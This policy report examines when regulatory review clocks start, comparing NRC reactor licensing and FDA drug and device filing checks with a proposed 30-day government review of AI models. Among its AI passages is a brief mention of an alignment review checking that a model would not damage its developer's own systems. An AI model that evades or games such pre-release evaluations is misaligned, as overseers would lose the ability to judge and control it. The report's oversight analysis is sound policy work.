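# When a safety review clock starts, and how a review can cover the AI model that is actually released

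## What a review clock measures and what an AI model release contains

A review clock is the period within which a regulator must, or aims to, decide on a submission. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses review clocks for applications to build or run reactors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses them for applications to sell drugs and medical devices. Review clocks are new for AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, asks developers to voluntarily let the US government examine certain models for 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

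A thirty-day review period means little until somebody has settled which event starts the count and what exactly the reviewers are examining. If the count starts with a first letter, reviewers may get far fewer than thirty days of working access to the model. If the developer keeps training the model during the review, they may spend the whole period on a version that nobody will ever use. Drug regulators have less of this trouble because a company cannot easily change the molecule halfway through a review, whereas an AI developer can change how its product behaves in an afternoon by editing a paragraph of instructions.

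### The stages of a review

Reviews of quite different products go through much the same stages. The regulator receives a submission from the applicant. Staff then carry out an acceptance review, a short check that the submission contains enough to begin the full review. They check that the safety analysis is included but don't yet assess its quality. If the submission passes, the clock starts and specialists begin the substantive review, in which they read the analysis, question the applicant and sometimes run their own tests. The regulator then makes its decision. If it approves, the applicant may release the product, for example by starting construction, shipping a drug or launching a service.

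Where the clock starts in this sequence affects how long the reviewer has with the launch version and how long the developer waits. Suppose the reviewer has 30 days, and a developer sends its documents on 1 March, opens access to a model on 11 March and delivers the version it means to launch on 26 March. If the clock starts when the documents arrive, the deadline is 31 March, and the reviewer gets 20 days with some version of the model but only five with the launch version. If the clock starts when the launch version arrives, the deadline is 25 April, and the developer waits 25 days longer.

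A clock that starts on receipt favours applicants who file early with incomplete applications, since they can supply the missing pieces while the clock runs. If the clock instead starts when the application is complete, the regulator can delay its own deadline by finding another gap.

### How developers make a model

The models discussed in this report are large language models. Such a model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights. A program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights contain everything the model learned in training and determine much of how it behaves.

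The weights start out as random values. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the fragment that actually came next. This stage needs the most computing power and data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that policies on access to either strongly affect it. The pretrained model can continue a text but is a poor assistant.

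In post-training, the developer trains the same weights further on examples of good answers and on tasks where a human or an automatic grader rewards success. The model learns to follow instructions, write working code and refuse some requests. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reported in February 2026, from the same international study, that capability gains increasingly come from this stage. A reviewer who examines a model before post-training ends can therefore miss much of what the finished model can do. Developers also often overlap and repeat stages, so there is no clear boundary between them.

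During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints or snapshots. Two checkpoints of the same model saved a week apart have different weights but share a name. Developers also keep other versions of a model, including safeguards-off versions, which have refusals or filters removed. Testers use these to measure the most a model can do. A system card is a developer's published report on how it tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards.

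In the last weeks before a launch, developers correct clumsy formatting, train the model to follow instructions more closely, and adjust refusals that come too often or too rarely. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, is an early case in which the developer named both a near-final checkpoint and a release checkpoint (OpenAI, 2024). Anthropic put a first early version of Claude Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review (a check that the model would not itself do damage inside the company's systems). The system card for the finished model is dated 7 April, six weeks later. In that card, Anthropic says it generally evaluates several snapshots and bases its final judgment of risk on the release candidates together with the trends it saw during training.

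A 30-day review that starts when the first usable version appears takes up most of those six weeks before launch, and the reviewers spend much of it on weights that are still changing. If the review starts when the weights are final, the launch has to wait a month.

### The layers of a released system

Users interact with the released system, which consists of the weights plus the system prompt, safeguards, tools and serving software around them. The developer can change most of these parts without changing the weights.

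| Layer | What it is | Can it change without touching the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | No; further training makes a new checkpoint |
| Numerical precision | How many bits the computer uses for each weight | A borderline case: rounding needs no training, but it does alter the stored numbers |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text | Yes, by editing text |
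| Safeguards | Filters, rerouting of risky requests, account checks, and refusals that the model learned in training | Yes, except for the learned refusals |
| Tools | Web search, code execution, access to files and other programs | Yes |
| Serving software | The programs and chips that run the model, with settings for speed, randomness and length of reasoning | Yes |

Rounding a model's weights to a lower precision saves a lot of memory and money. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight and half a terabyte at 4 bits. The rounded model usually answers much as the original did. But where two possible continuations were almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks, and in a long task one different choice early on may lead to a completely different result.

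The record suggests that the system prompt has more than a minor effect on safety. When Anthropic tested its 5.1 model on claude.ai, its chat service, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations. With the previous model, Claude Fable 5, the company had found some regressions in responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic reported in that model's system card that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with the safety issues it found there, and that it was still working to address them in training. This quick repair was probably sensible, but it applies to the chat service. A business that reaches the same weights through the API, the interface by which one program sends text to another, and writes its own system prompt does not automatically get those updates.

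The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes "defence-in-depth", a strategy in which developers combine protections in training, deployment and post-release monitoring so that one failure does less harm. A reviewer who examines only the model's weights therefore misses the protections outside them. If the reviewer examines only the finished service, it is hard to tell which layer stopped a harmful request, or what would happen if the developer later loosened that layer.

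Developers do adjust safeguards after launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the first Fable model in June, said that the safeguards were conservative, that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The company promised to reduce these false alarms as quickly as it could, and later announced an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards for that purpose without changing the product's name.

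### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's release of 9 November 2026 illustrates the problem of defining what is under review. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two products as "the same underlying model". Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations that apply through a verification program for life sciences or cybersecurity. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. Both also have an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly, so one set of weights yields four combinations of product and speed, not counting variations in the system prompt.

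According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send queries that trigger the model's cybersecurity safeguards to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and queries that trigger its biology safeguards to Claude Opus 5. API customers have to configure this fallback themselves. Where the fallback is active, an examiner testing Fable 5.2's knowledge of dangerous biology would be testing Opus 5 on many questions.

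Suppose a government had reviewed this release against a 30-day clock. Which of the two products would it have reviewed?

Testing Fable would have shown what an ordinary user can get and how well the safeguards resist attempts to get round them. It would have shown much less about what the weights can do in the fields that worry governments. Anthropic's benchmark table reflects this, with mostly Fable's scores but Mythos's for the two cybersecurity tests and the protein design test. It gives both models' scores for one benchmark of scientific work, 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. That is consistent with the safeguards barely reducing performance outside the guarded fields, but one pair of scores is weak evidence.

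Testing Mythos would have come closer to measuring the underlying capability, but it would not have shown whether Fable's filters work. The name "Mythos" may also cover more than one configuration. In the card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. The card's introduction suggests that the first description is accurate for customers. Life-science users get the life-science safeguards relaxed through their program, and the company planned to relax the cybersecurity safeguards through a separate one. The safeguards a customer encounters in Mythos may therefore depend on which vetting that customer has passed.

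A reviewer would want a version without safeguards to find the upper limit of a model's capability. Anthropic gives outside evaluators different iterations of a model, for example with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Because harmlessness training changes the weights, the version that best shows the worst the model could do has weights that match neither product. A reviewer who relies on that version needs some argument that the result also applies to the products.

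In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card for the Fable 5 generation that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, went on general release. Approving "the model" based on Fable's test results would have been far too permissive for Mythos. Refusing approval based on the unsafeguarded version would have kept the public from using a product that may well have been acceptable. To avoid both mistakes, a review has to identify the checkpoint and assess each safeguard setting separately, together with the rules on who may access the model under that setting.

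### Who tests models before release

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of the 5.1 models in-house. Under its own policy, a company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final judgment on risk.

Three outside bodies recur in the documents of 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal government's testing centre for AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had earlier agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI on access to major new models before and after their release. The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and it depends on developers for access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes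 the first time the institute had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release. The institute seems to have had access again two months later, since Mowshowitz's commentary on the 5.2 system card has a heading for its tests.

METR is a research nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, especially how much AI research they can do. Its work on Mythos 5.1 is an example of the access and information an outside tester may get. Anthropic gave METR API access for 10 business days, with the model's reasoning visible (METR, 2026). It also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR based its assessment mainly on the information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models, with its own tests as a small supplement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and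 METR signed off on the final text.

METR (2026) dated its observations of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the launch. In a separate report on Anthropic's research, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early". An outsider cannot tell from that label alone how much training followed.

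## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides an application is complete

The NRC starts its technical review of a reactor only after it accepts the application. The acceptance review usually takes about 30 days, which is also the total time that Executive Order 14409 asks AI developers to give the government with a model.

### From tendered to docketed

Section 2.101 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 2.101) sets out the procedure for most reactor applications. Under the current text, eCFR's *Filing of application*, a company may talk informally with NRC staff before it files. Once it files, the NRC treats the application as "tendered" and makes a copy public. Staff then generally have 30 days to decide whether the application is complete and acceptable for docketing. In selected cases, the Commission (the presidential appointees who head the agency) can have staff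 also judge technical adequacy at this stage, and the check then generally takes 60 days.

If the application passes, the NRC assigns it a docket number and asks for further copies. The docketing date is the day those copies reach the agency, rather than the day of the decision. If the application fails, the NRC must tell the applicant how it is deficient.

A company may also file some applications in two parts, one on safety and one on the environment, up to six months apart. The NRC can docket whichever part is complete and start reviewing it before the other arrives.

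A separate NRC regulation, 10 CFR 2.815, *Docketing and acceptance review* (2007), covers design certifications, in which the NRC approves a standard reactor design that later applicants can reuse. The process is nearly the same. The application starts as tendered, and staff generally decide within 30 days whether it is complete. Here too the Commission may choose to consider technical adequacy, but this regulation doesn't allow extra time for it.

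### Completeness and technical sufficiency

The regulations don't specify what "complete and acceptable" means in practice, so staff instructions set out two tests. For completeness, staff check, largely with checklists, whether the application contains every part that the regulations require. For technical sufficiency, they judge whether those parts are detailed enough for specialists to finish their review on a predictable schedule. A one-page accident analysis under the right heading might pass the completeness test, but it would fail the test for technical sufficiency.

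The second test became routine in 2007, when the NRC expected a wave of applications for combined licences, which let a company build a plant and, subject to conditions, operate it. According to the NRC's *Acceptance Review Process for Design Certification and Combined License Applications* (2007), the Commission told staff in June 2007 to judge these applications within 60 days on technical sufficiency as well as completeness. An application then needed enough information for staff to begin the detailed review and complete it within a predictable time.

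Seven years later, the NRC's *Acceptance Review Process for Early Site Permit, Design Certification, and Combined License* (2014) set a stricter standard by replacing "begin" with "conduct". A specialist can begin reading a chapter on emergency cooling while the test data are still missing, but can't reach a conclusion without them. Under the revised instruction, staff therefore ask whether the applicant has finished all the necessary testing, whether significant analyses are missing, and whether they could reach a decision after a reasonable number of rounds of questions, defined as two to four.

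Some of the criteria require more than checking that documents are present. Where an applicant departs from the NRC's standard review plan, staff ask whether the justification seems adequate. They also ask whether a new safety feature creates a gap in knowledge. A reviewer could hardly answer either question without forming an opinion about the engineering. The instruction's definition of a technical deficiency also includes incorrect information, which a full review is usually meant to find.

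The NRC seems to have been aware of this overlap. Under the 2014 instruction, branch chiefs must confirm that each deficiency belongs in the acceptance review and not in the detailed one. But this depends on their judgement, and two competent chiefs could decide differently. The risk is greatest for applicants with novel designs, because their applications contain more material that the standard plan does not cover. Without the second test, however, staff would have to promise a schedule for work whose size they had not estimated.

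The acceptance review has three possible outcomes. The NRC can docket the application and send the applicant a review schedule. It can decline to docket the application, and the applicant may then fix the problems and file again. Staff check the new material in less than 60 days. Or the NRC can keep the application in its tendered state while the applicant supplies specific missing information, if that can be done within six months. Staff are not to work on the technical review during that time. The 60-day check and the six-month wait can therefore delay the start of the review clock by eight months.

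The NRC now uses the instruction *Acceptance Review Process for New Nuclear Facility Licensing Applications* (2021), known as LIC-117. It has the same purpose and keeps the six-month limit on tendered applications, but leaves staff some flexibility. The NRC had already used that flexibility for a company called Oklo.

### Oklo's Aurora application

On 11 March 2020 Oklo applied for a combined licence for the Aurora, a reactor of about 1.5 megawatts that it wanted to build at the Idaho National Laboratory. This was the first combined licence application for an advanced fission design that the NRC accepted for review, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application*.

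The NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), a letter to Oklo's chief executive, reports that staff found many gaps in the application and could not work out a full review schedule. The NRC would normally have listed the gaps and left the application tendered, but on 5 June 2020 it told Oklo that it would docket the application under a new two-step process. In Step 1, which staff expected to take five months, Oklo would supply the missing information on four basic subjects. Step 2 would be the full technical review. The agency still committed to finishing both steps within its standard 36 months.

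Of the four subjects, staff soon closed the question of which regulations applied to the Aurora and merged quality assurance into another subject. That left two, both central to the design. One was the maximum credible accident, the worst accident that the designers consider realistic and that the plant must withstand. The other was safety classification, which determines which parts must meet the strictest standards. Oklo maintained that the Aurora needed no safety-related parts to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or hold in radioactive material. That may be true of a very small reactor, but staff wanted to see how the company had reached its conclusion, and they thought it kept sending concepts when they had asked for technical detail.

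| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2020 | Oklo files the application |
| 5 June 2020 | NRC decides to docket it in two steps |
| 30 October 2020 | Oklo answers the formal questions |
| 17 November 2020 | NRC finds the answers insufficient and extends Step 1 |
| 2 December 2020 | Oklo asks the NRC to pause |
| 2 July 2021 | Oklo submits two reports on its methods |
| 5 August 2021 | NRC lists what the reports lack |
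| October 2021 | Oklo submits revised reports |
| 6 January 2022 | NRC rejects the reports and denies the application |

The NRC denied Oklo's application under 10 CFR 2.108, which allows a denial when the applicant fails to supply requested information in time. The staff made no finding on whether the Aurora was safe, and Oklo could apply again. Oklo had submitted the application almost 22 months earlier, according to an NRC (2022) news release. The application never reached the full technical review during that time.

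Six months in the tendered state would have ended in early December 2020, almost exactly when Oklo asked for a pause. If the NRC had followed its usual course, it would probably have returned the application about a year earlier with a list of gaps, instead of issuing a public denial that outsiders could easily mistake for a verdict on safety. It also would not have committed to a 36-month schedule for a review it could not yet plan.

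The NRC's choice is partly defensible. Docketing the application led to audits, formal questions and public meetings, which settled one subject, and Oklo's own request accounts for a good part of the delay. One unusually thin application can't prove that early acceptance always fails, but in this case the NRC clearly declared a review open when its specialists lacked the material to carry it out.

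According to the letter, Oklo also discussed many topics with staff before filing but failed to work their feedback into the application. After those discussions, it changed the design or its technical basis, so some of them no longer applied. An AI developer creates the same problem if it briefs a reviewer on one checkpoint and then trains the model further.

### TerraPower's Kemmerer plant

TerraPower's application for a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, went much more smoothly. The company filed in March 2024, and the NRC docketed the application that May. Staff finished their safety evaluation in December 2025, and the Commission authorised the construction permit in March 2026. The NRC's list of licensing efficiencies gives 27 months and 18 months for this permit, apparently the planned and actual times. The 18 months run from docketing to the safety evaluation, but TerraPower waited about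 two years from filing to permit.

The comparison with Oklo is a little unfair. A construction permit requires only a preliminary design, because the company must later apply for an operating licence, whereas Oklo's type of application had to contain the complete design. The NRC also accelerated the Kemmerer review after President Trump ordered it to work faster, so the quality of the application doesn't fully explain the speed of the review. Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* lists the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor among the milestones that the NRC claimed a year after that order.

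### Four clocks that start and stop at different points

Two recent measures set deadlines for reactor reviews. The first is section 207 of the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which the NRC's *Combined License Review Performance and Reporting* (2026) summarises. Once the agency has accepted a qualifying application for docketing, it has 18 months to issue the safety evaluation and the environmental review, two years to complete any necessary hearings, and 25 months to make the final decision. If it misses a deadline, a senior official must inform the Commission within 30 days, and an overrun of 90 days requires a report to Congress.

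Few applications qualify under section 207. The applicant must be seeking a combined licence for a design that the NRC has certified, or one substantially similar to a design it has licensed. The site must be at or directly next to a present or former commercial nuclear plant.

Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, is broader. Section 5(a), in the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), directs the NRC to set deadlines for its final decisions of at most 18 months for an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type, and at most one year for an application to keep an existing reactor running. The new rules should allow tolling (pausing the clock) only for "applicant failure", and a reasonably diligent applicant must be able to get through the process in the time allowed. Fixed caps on the hourly fees that the NRC collects are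 supposed to enforce the deadlines.

The order's clock starts with "the first required step in the regulatory process", which the order does not define. Filing is an obvious candidate, since nobody can get a licence without it. Docketing is also required, but it comes after the tendered application and the acceptance review.

The NRC's own schedules use a different start and end. On the day of the order, the agency cut the time its milestones allow staff for most large reactor applications from 30, 36 or 42 months to 18. According to the NRC's page on the schedules, the 18 months run from the end of the acceptance review only to the final safety evaluation. Hearings and the Commission's vote may still follow. The order, according to the same page, refers to the final decision, not the safety evaluation.

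| Rule | Limit | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE Act, qualifying combined licences | 18 months | Docketing | Safety evaluation and environmental review |
| ADVANCE Act, qualifying combined licences | 25 months | Docketing | Final decision |
| Executive Order 14300, new reactors | 18 months | "First required step" | Final decision |
| NRC milestones, new reactors | 18 months | End of the acceptance review | Final safety evaluation |
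| NRC fee cap | A sum of money | Acceptance of a complete application | Final decision |

Suppose a company files a qualifying application on 1 January 2027 and the NRC dockets it 60 days later, on 2 March. The NRC's milestone for completing the safety evaluation is then 2 September 2028. If filing is the first required step, the executive order calls for a final decision by 1 July 2028, two months before that milestone, even though the decision depends on the evaluation. The ADVANCE Act allows the NRC until 2 April 2029, nine months after the executive order's deadline. The NRC could therefore meet its own milestone and the Act's deadline but miss the executive order's.

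### What the NRC put into its 2026 rules

The order gave the agency 18 months to issue final rules. In March, Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that officials expected to meet the 23 November deadline. On 1 December 2026, however, the NRC was still leaving fixed deadlines for final decisions to "a future rulemaking". The regulations therefore do not yet contain the binding 18-month limit on those decisions that the order called for, although the agency has promised to keep to it.

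The NRC caps fees for applications it accepts from 1 October 2026. The cap is either a standard amount for that type of application or a lower amount that staff calculate for the particular case. Under the NRC's *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps* (2026), staff begin counting costs against the cap when they accept a complete application. They may raise the cap only after applicant failure, which means acts or omissions that cause substantial delay or significant extra work, that a diligent applicant could reasonably have avoided, and that the NRC did not cause. One example is a request to pause the review, like the one Oklo made in December 2020.

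Other rules shorten the time between the safety evaluation and the final decision. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) took effect in May and loosened the requirements for hearings that the agency must hold even when nobody objects. Contested hearings will start as soon as practicable after the NRC admits an objection, rather than after staff finish the technical review. The target for most cases is about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In November the agency also limited its independent expert committee's work to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

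These changes matter more under the executive order, whose clock runs until the final decision, than under the NRC's milestones, which stop earlier. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) had proposed the simpler step of including the Commission's own review time in the agency's published schedules.

### Work that moves ahead of the clock

A deadline that runs from docketing gives staff a reason to be stricter about what they docket. The 2014 instruction allowed up to four rounds of questions, and applicants normally have 30 days to answer each. Waiting for four rounds of answers takes about a tenth of a 42-month schedule but more than a fifth of an 18-month one, not counting the time NRC staff need to read them. A gap that staff might once have left for the detailed review now threatens the deadline, so the safest response is to ask for the missing material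 before docketing the application.

The fee cap also gives the NRC a reason to do more work before it accepts an application. It can bill for every hour before acceptance, but afterward it cannot bill for hours above the cap unless the applicant is at fault. Under the ADVANCE Act (govinfo, 2024), developers of advanced reactors pay a reduced rate even before they apply, provided they have given the NRC a plan for their licensing project. This pre-application discount ends in September 2030. The reduced rate is $154 an hour, compared with the standard $337 (Electric Energy Online, 2026). At the reduced rate, a company that used 2,000 hours of staff time before filing would pay $308,000, and no cap would apply if the work took longer.

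Applicants have their own reasons to prepare longer, since a rejection would delay and embarrass them. The NRC offers a readiness assessment, in which staff read a draft and point out gaps. Under the 2014 instruction, staff were to plan this at least six months before the expected filing date. The NRC does not treat a good result as a promise to docket the application. The assessment is voluntary, so it would not count as the order's "first required step", even on a strict reading.

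Work done before docketing can be useful. Oklo's case suggests that finding a missing accident analysis before docketing is much better than finding it afterwards, and the NRC credits early engagement, among other practices, for an environmental review it completed in 17 months. But the headline figures don't show whether the NRC is working faster or just doing more of the work before the application is filed. The NRC says its new milestones are about 47 percent shorter on average than the old ones. If a company spends an extra year answering staff questions before it files, the milestone figures improve even though the company waits just as long.

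There is little data on how long companies spend in pre-application talks or whether that time is growing, because the NRC's table of milestones leaves out everything before the end of the acceptance review. The Oklo letter offers one rough data point. It cites records of early meetings by their NRC library numbers, which encode the date of entry. The oldest of these records appear to date from February 2018, two years before Oklo filed. Measuring any change across the industry would require the NRC to publish the date of first contact for each project, along with the dates of filing and docketing.

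## How the Food and Drug Administration refuses incomplete drug and device submissions

The FDA checks new applications for completeness much as the NRC does, but within a fixed period. It also receives far more applications, so researchers can study how often it refuses them, why, and what happens to them afterwards.

### The filing decision

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company sends the FDA a new drug application with the results of its laboratory and clinical studies, a description of how it makes the drug and a draft label. Section 314.101 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 314.101), current text in eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, gives the agency 60 days from receipt to decide whether to file the application. Filing an application here means that FDA staff have found it "sufficiently complete to permit a substantive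 review". Otherwise, the FDA refuses to file it and must give the reason in writing.

The regulation lists nine grounds on which the FDA may refuse to file an application. Several concern paperwork problems, such as a missing application form, the wrong format, or the lack of an English translation, an environmental assessment, or a statement on whether the clinical trials followed the rules on ethics review and informed consent. Two cover applications that are unnecessary or use the wrong route, such as one for a copy of an existing drug that could go through the simpler procedure for generics. The broadest ground is that the application "does not on its face contain" information that the law requires. This ground leaves the FDA the most room for judgement, because the agency has to decide how little a section can contain before it counts as missing.

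The FDA's *Good Review Practice* (2025), a manual for staff at its drug centre, tries to limit that judgement by separating filing issues from review issues. A filing issue makes the application unreviewable, administratively incomplete or inconsistent with the regulations on its face. A review issue requires in-depth study and complex judgement, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Staff should refuse an application only for filing issues. For example, an application that omits the main statistical analysis promised in the trial protocol has a filing issue, while one that includes the analysis but deals badly with patients who dropped out normally has a review issue. According to the manual, many problems don't fit easily into either category, and the decision often depends on the size of the gap.

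Under the manual, the design of a trial is a review issue unless the FDA has already told the company that the design was unacceptable, in which case staff may treat it as a reason to refuse the application. This is fair to companies, which can avoid a refusal by following the advice, but it means that the wording of a letter sent years before the application may determine whether the review can begin. The NRC's test of technical sufficiency addresses similar issues.

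Staff tell the company early about small gaps that it can close within the 60 days, such as broken links or a missing financial disclosure form. If they already expect to refuse the application for a bigger reason, they list the small gaps in the refusal letter instead. The drug centre cannot postpone the decision beyond day 60, whereas the NRC may keep an application in its tendered state for six months.

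For the most novel drugs, the company and the FDA can also agree before submission on what a complete application will contain. Under the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, they may let a few minor parts arrive up to 30 days after the rest, provided that reviewers can start without them. For example, the company might submit 12 months of data from a stability study, which measures how long the drug keeps, and add the 15-month results later. The full report of a large clinical trial must be in the initial submission. If an agreed part arrives after the 30 days, the FDA may refuse the whole application.

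### Receipt, filing and the user-fee deadline

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency commits to deadlines. It aims to act on 90 percent of applications within ten months for a standard review and six months for a priority review, which is for drugs that could be a significant improvement. When these periods start depends on the type of drug.

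The count starts on the filing date for new biological products, including vaccines, and for new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active part the FDA has never approved before. For other new drugs, it starts on the date of receipt. The table gives the goals for applications that the FDA receives on 1 February 2027, assuming the agency files them and no major amendment extends the review.

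| Type of drug | Clock starts | Standard goal | Priority goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New molecular entity | Filing date, 2 April 2027 | 2 February 2028 | 2 October 2027 |
| Other new drug | Date of receipt, 1 February 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 1 August 2027 |

The specialists have the full ten months after the filing check to review a new molecular entity. For other drugs, the check takes up about a fifth of a standard review and a third of a priority review.

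The filing date always falls 60 days after receipt, even if staff decide by day 20 whether to accept the application. This removes part of the problem with clocks that start when an application is complete, because the FDA cannot gain time by checking slowly. It can still refuse the application, but it must then give its reasons in a letter and may have to defend them.

A different rule applies to generic drugs. If staff find that a generic application was substantially complete when the company submitted it, the FDA treats the submission date as the date of receipt and counts its review time from then, so the time spent on the check counts toward the review. An incomplete application does not start the clock.

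### Filing over protest

A company that disagrees with a refusal has 30 days to ask for an informal conference with the FDA. If the company still wants a review after the conference, the agency must file the application "over protest" and review it in full, even if the company hasn't closed the gaps.

Few applicants would want a review over protest, because the FDA generally won't read new material the company sends during the review or ask questions. The company also loses its scheduled meetings with the reviewers. If the FDA declines to approve the drug, the usual deadlines don't apply to a resubmission, and staff will review it when they have time.

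At the biologics centre, which handles vaccines, an application filed over protest also lost any right to a priority review under the FDA's *SOPP 8404.1* (2023). The company got back only 75 percent of its original application fee and had to pay a new one unless it qualified for a waiver. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Refuse-to-File Letter for mRNA-based Vaccine BLA* (2026), an article by a law firm, puts the extra fee at $1.2 million. The FDA replaced SOPP 8404.1 with a newer version on 1 April 2026, according to its list *Biologics Procedures (SOPPs)*.

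The two centres also restarted the clock at different points. Under 21 CFR 314.101, the new filing date for a drug is 60 days after the company asked for the conference. In the 2023 procedure for biologics, the suspended clock resumed on the day the centre received the request to file over protest.

### A decade of refusal letters

The best evidence on how the FDA uses this power comes from inside the agency. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021) covers every refusal letter that the drug centre sent for certain types of application submitted from 2008 to 2017, including new drug applications and requests to approve an existing drug for a new use or group of patients. Two investigators separately sorted the reasons in each letter into categories and agreed 91 percent of the time.

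The FDA received 2,475 such applications and refused 98 of them, or 4 percent. It refused five of those twice, so it sent 103 refusal letters. It refused new drug applications more often than requests for new uses (6.2 percent versus 1.9 percent).

Of the 644 reasons in the letters, about 85 percent concerned scientific or technical content, and the rest concerned organisation and legal requirements. About 45 percent of the letters cited gaps in the evidence that the drug worked, 37 percent cited gaps in the evidence on safety, and 26 percent cited both. In 27 letters, also 26 percent, the FDA pointed to earlier advice that the company had not followed. Oklo had a similar problem with the NRC.

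Companies resubmitted 53 of the 98 applications, a median of 182 days after the letter. By July 2019 the FDA had approved 38 of these, a median of 784 days after the original submission. That was roughly 16 to 18 months longer than the overall approval time for applications the agency reviewed in 2018. Another 37 applications were still unresolved a median of six years after the refusal.

These figures don't show that the refusals caused the delay. An application with no usable evidence of efficacy would probably have taken a long time anyway, and Chahal and colleagues had no matched group of applications that the FDA accepted for review. In *Refuse to File* (2017), a draft guidance for companies, the FDA argues that an early refusal can speed up approval because the company learns about the gap within two months instead of at the end of a full review. That is plausible, but Chahal and colleagues'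 study can't confirm it or rule it out.

Four companies insisted on a review over protest, and the FDA approved none of their applications. This is some evidence that the gaps were real, but there were only four cases, and the agency that had called the applications incomplete also made the final decisions.

There are few newer figures. In October 2025 the FDA reported that its drug centre had refused more than 200 applications over the previous ten years, and that companies took an average of 426 days to resubmit applications for new molecular entities. These numbers can't be compared with those in the study, which are less than half as large, because the agency did not say which types of application it had counted and a few very slow companies can raise an average far above the median. The FDA released the figures with the checklists its staff use in the filing check, which it had previously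 kept internal for new drugs. The biologics centre added its own checklists to its public procedure that December.

Outsiders rarely learn of a refusal when it happens. While an application is unapproved, the FDA generally may not disclose the refusal letter or even its existence. Companies may disclose it, but they announced only 16 of the 103 letters and mentioned only 35 of the 644 reasons for refusal. No company published a letter in full. The FDA later posted some letters when it approved the drugs, usually years after the refusal and with parts blacked out. In July 2019, the public still didn't know about 66 of the 103 letters.

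This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the FDA treats similar applications alike. PharmaVoice reported that the agency has proposed a rule under which it would no longer presume that an application's existence is confidential. The FDA has also paused a broader plan for openness after an unnamed company petitioned against it. That dispute was about complete response letters, in which the FDA declines to approve a drug after a full review.

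### Refuse to accept for medical devices

The check for medical devices is shorter. Most new devices that need FDA clearance go through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), in which the company argues that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under the agency's refuse-to-accept policy, staff have 15 calendar days to compare the submission with a checklist. If a required item is missing, they may refuse to accept the submission and put it on hold, and the company has 180 days to supply it. The review clock starts on the day the FDA received the version it later accepted, so the days spent checking it count towards the agency's deadline.

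Since October 2023 the FDA has required companies to submit most 510(k)s through eSTAR, an interactive electronic template. It chooses its questions according to earlier answers and marks a section as incomplete until the company has filled it in, so it catches many of the omissions on the checklist before the company submits anything. FDA staff then do a technical screening instead of the old acceptance review, also within 15 days, to confirm that the answers are accurate and the attachments are the right ones. If they aren't, the FDA puts the submission on hold for up to 180 days.

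A drop in refusals after such a change would be weak evidence that companies reach the full review sooner, because the figures, like the NRC's milestones, leave out the time a company spends on a missing test report before it submits.

A form works well for items that are clearly present or absent. An AI developer could use one to confirm that it had attached a report on cyberattack tests and named the checkpoint it tested. The reviewer would still have to check whether the developer meant to release that checkpoint.

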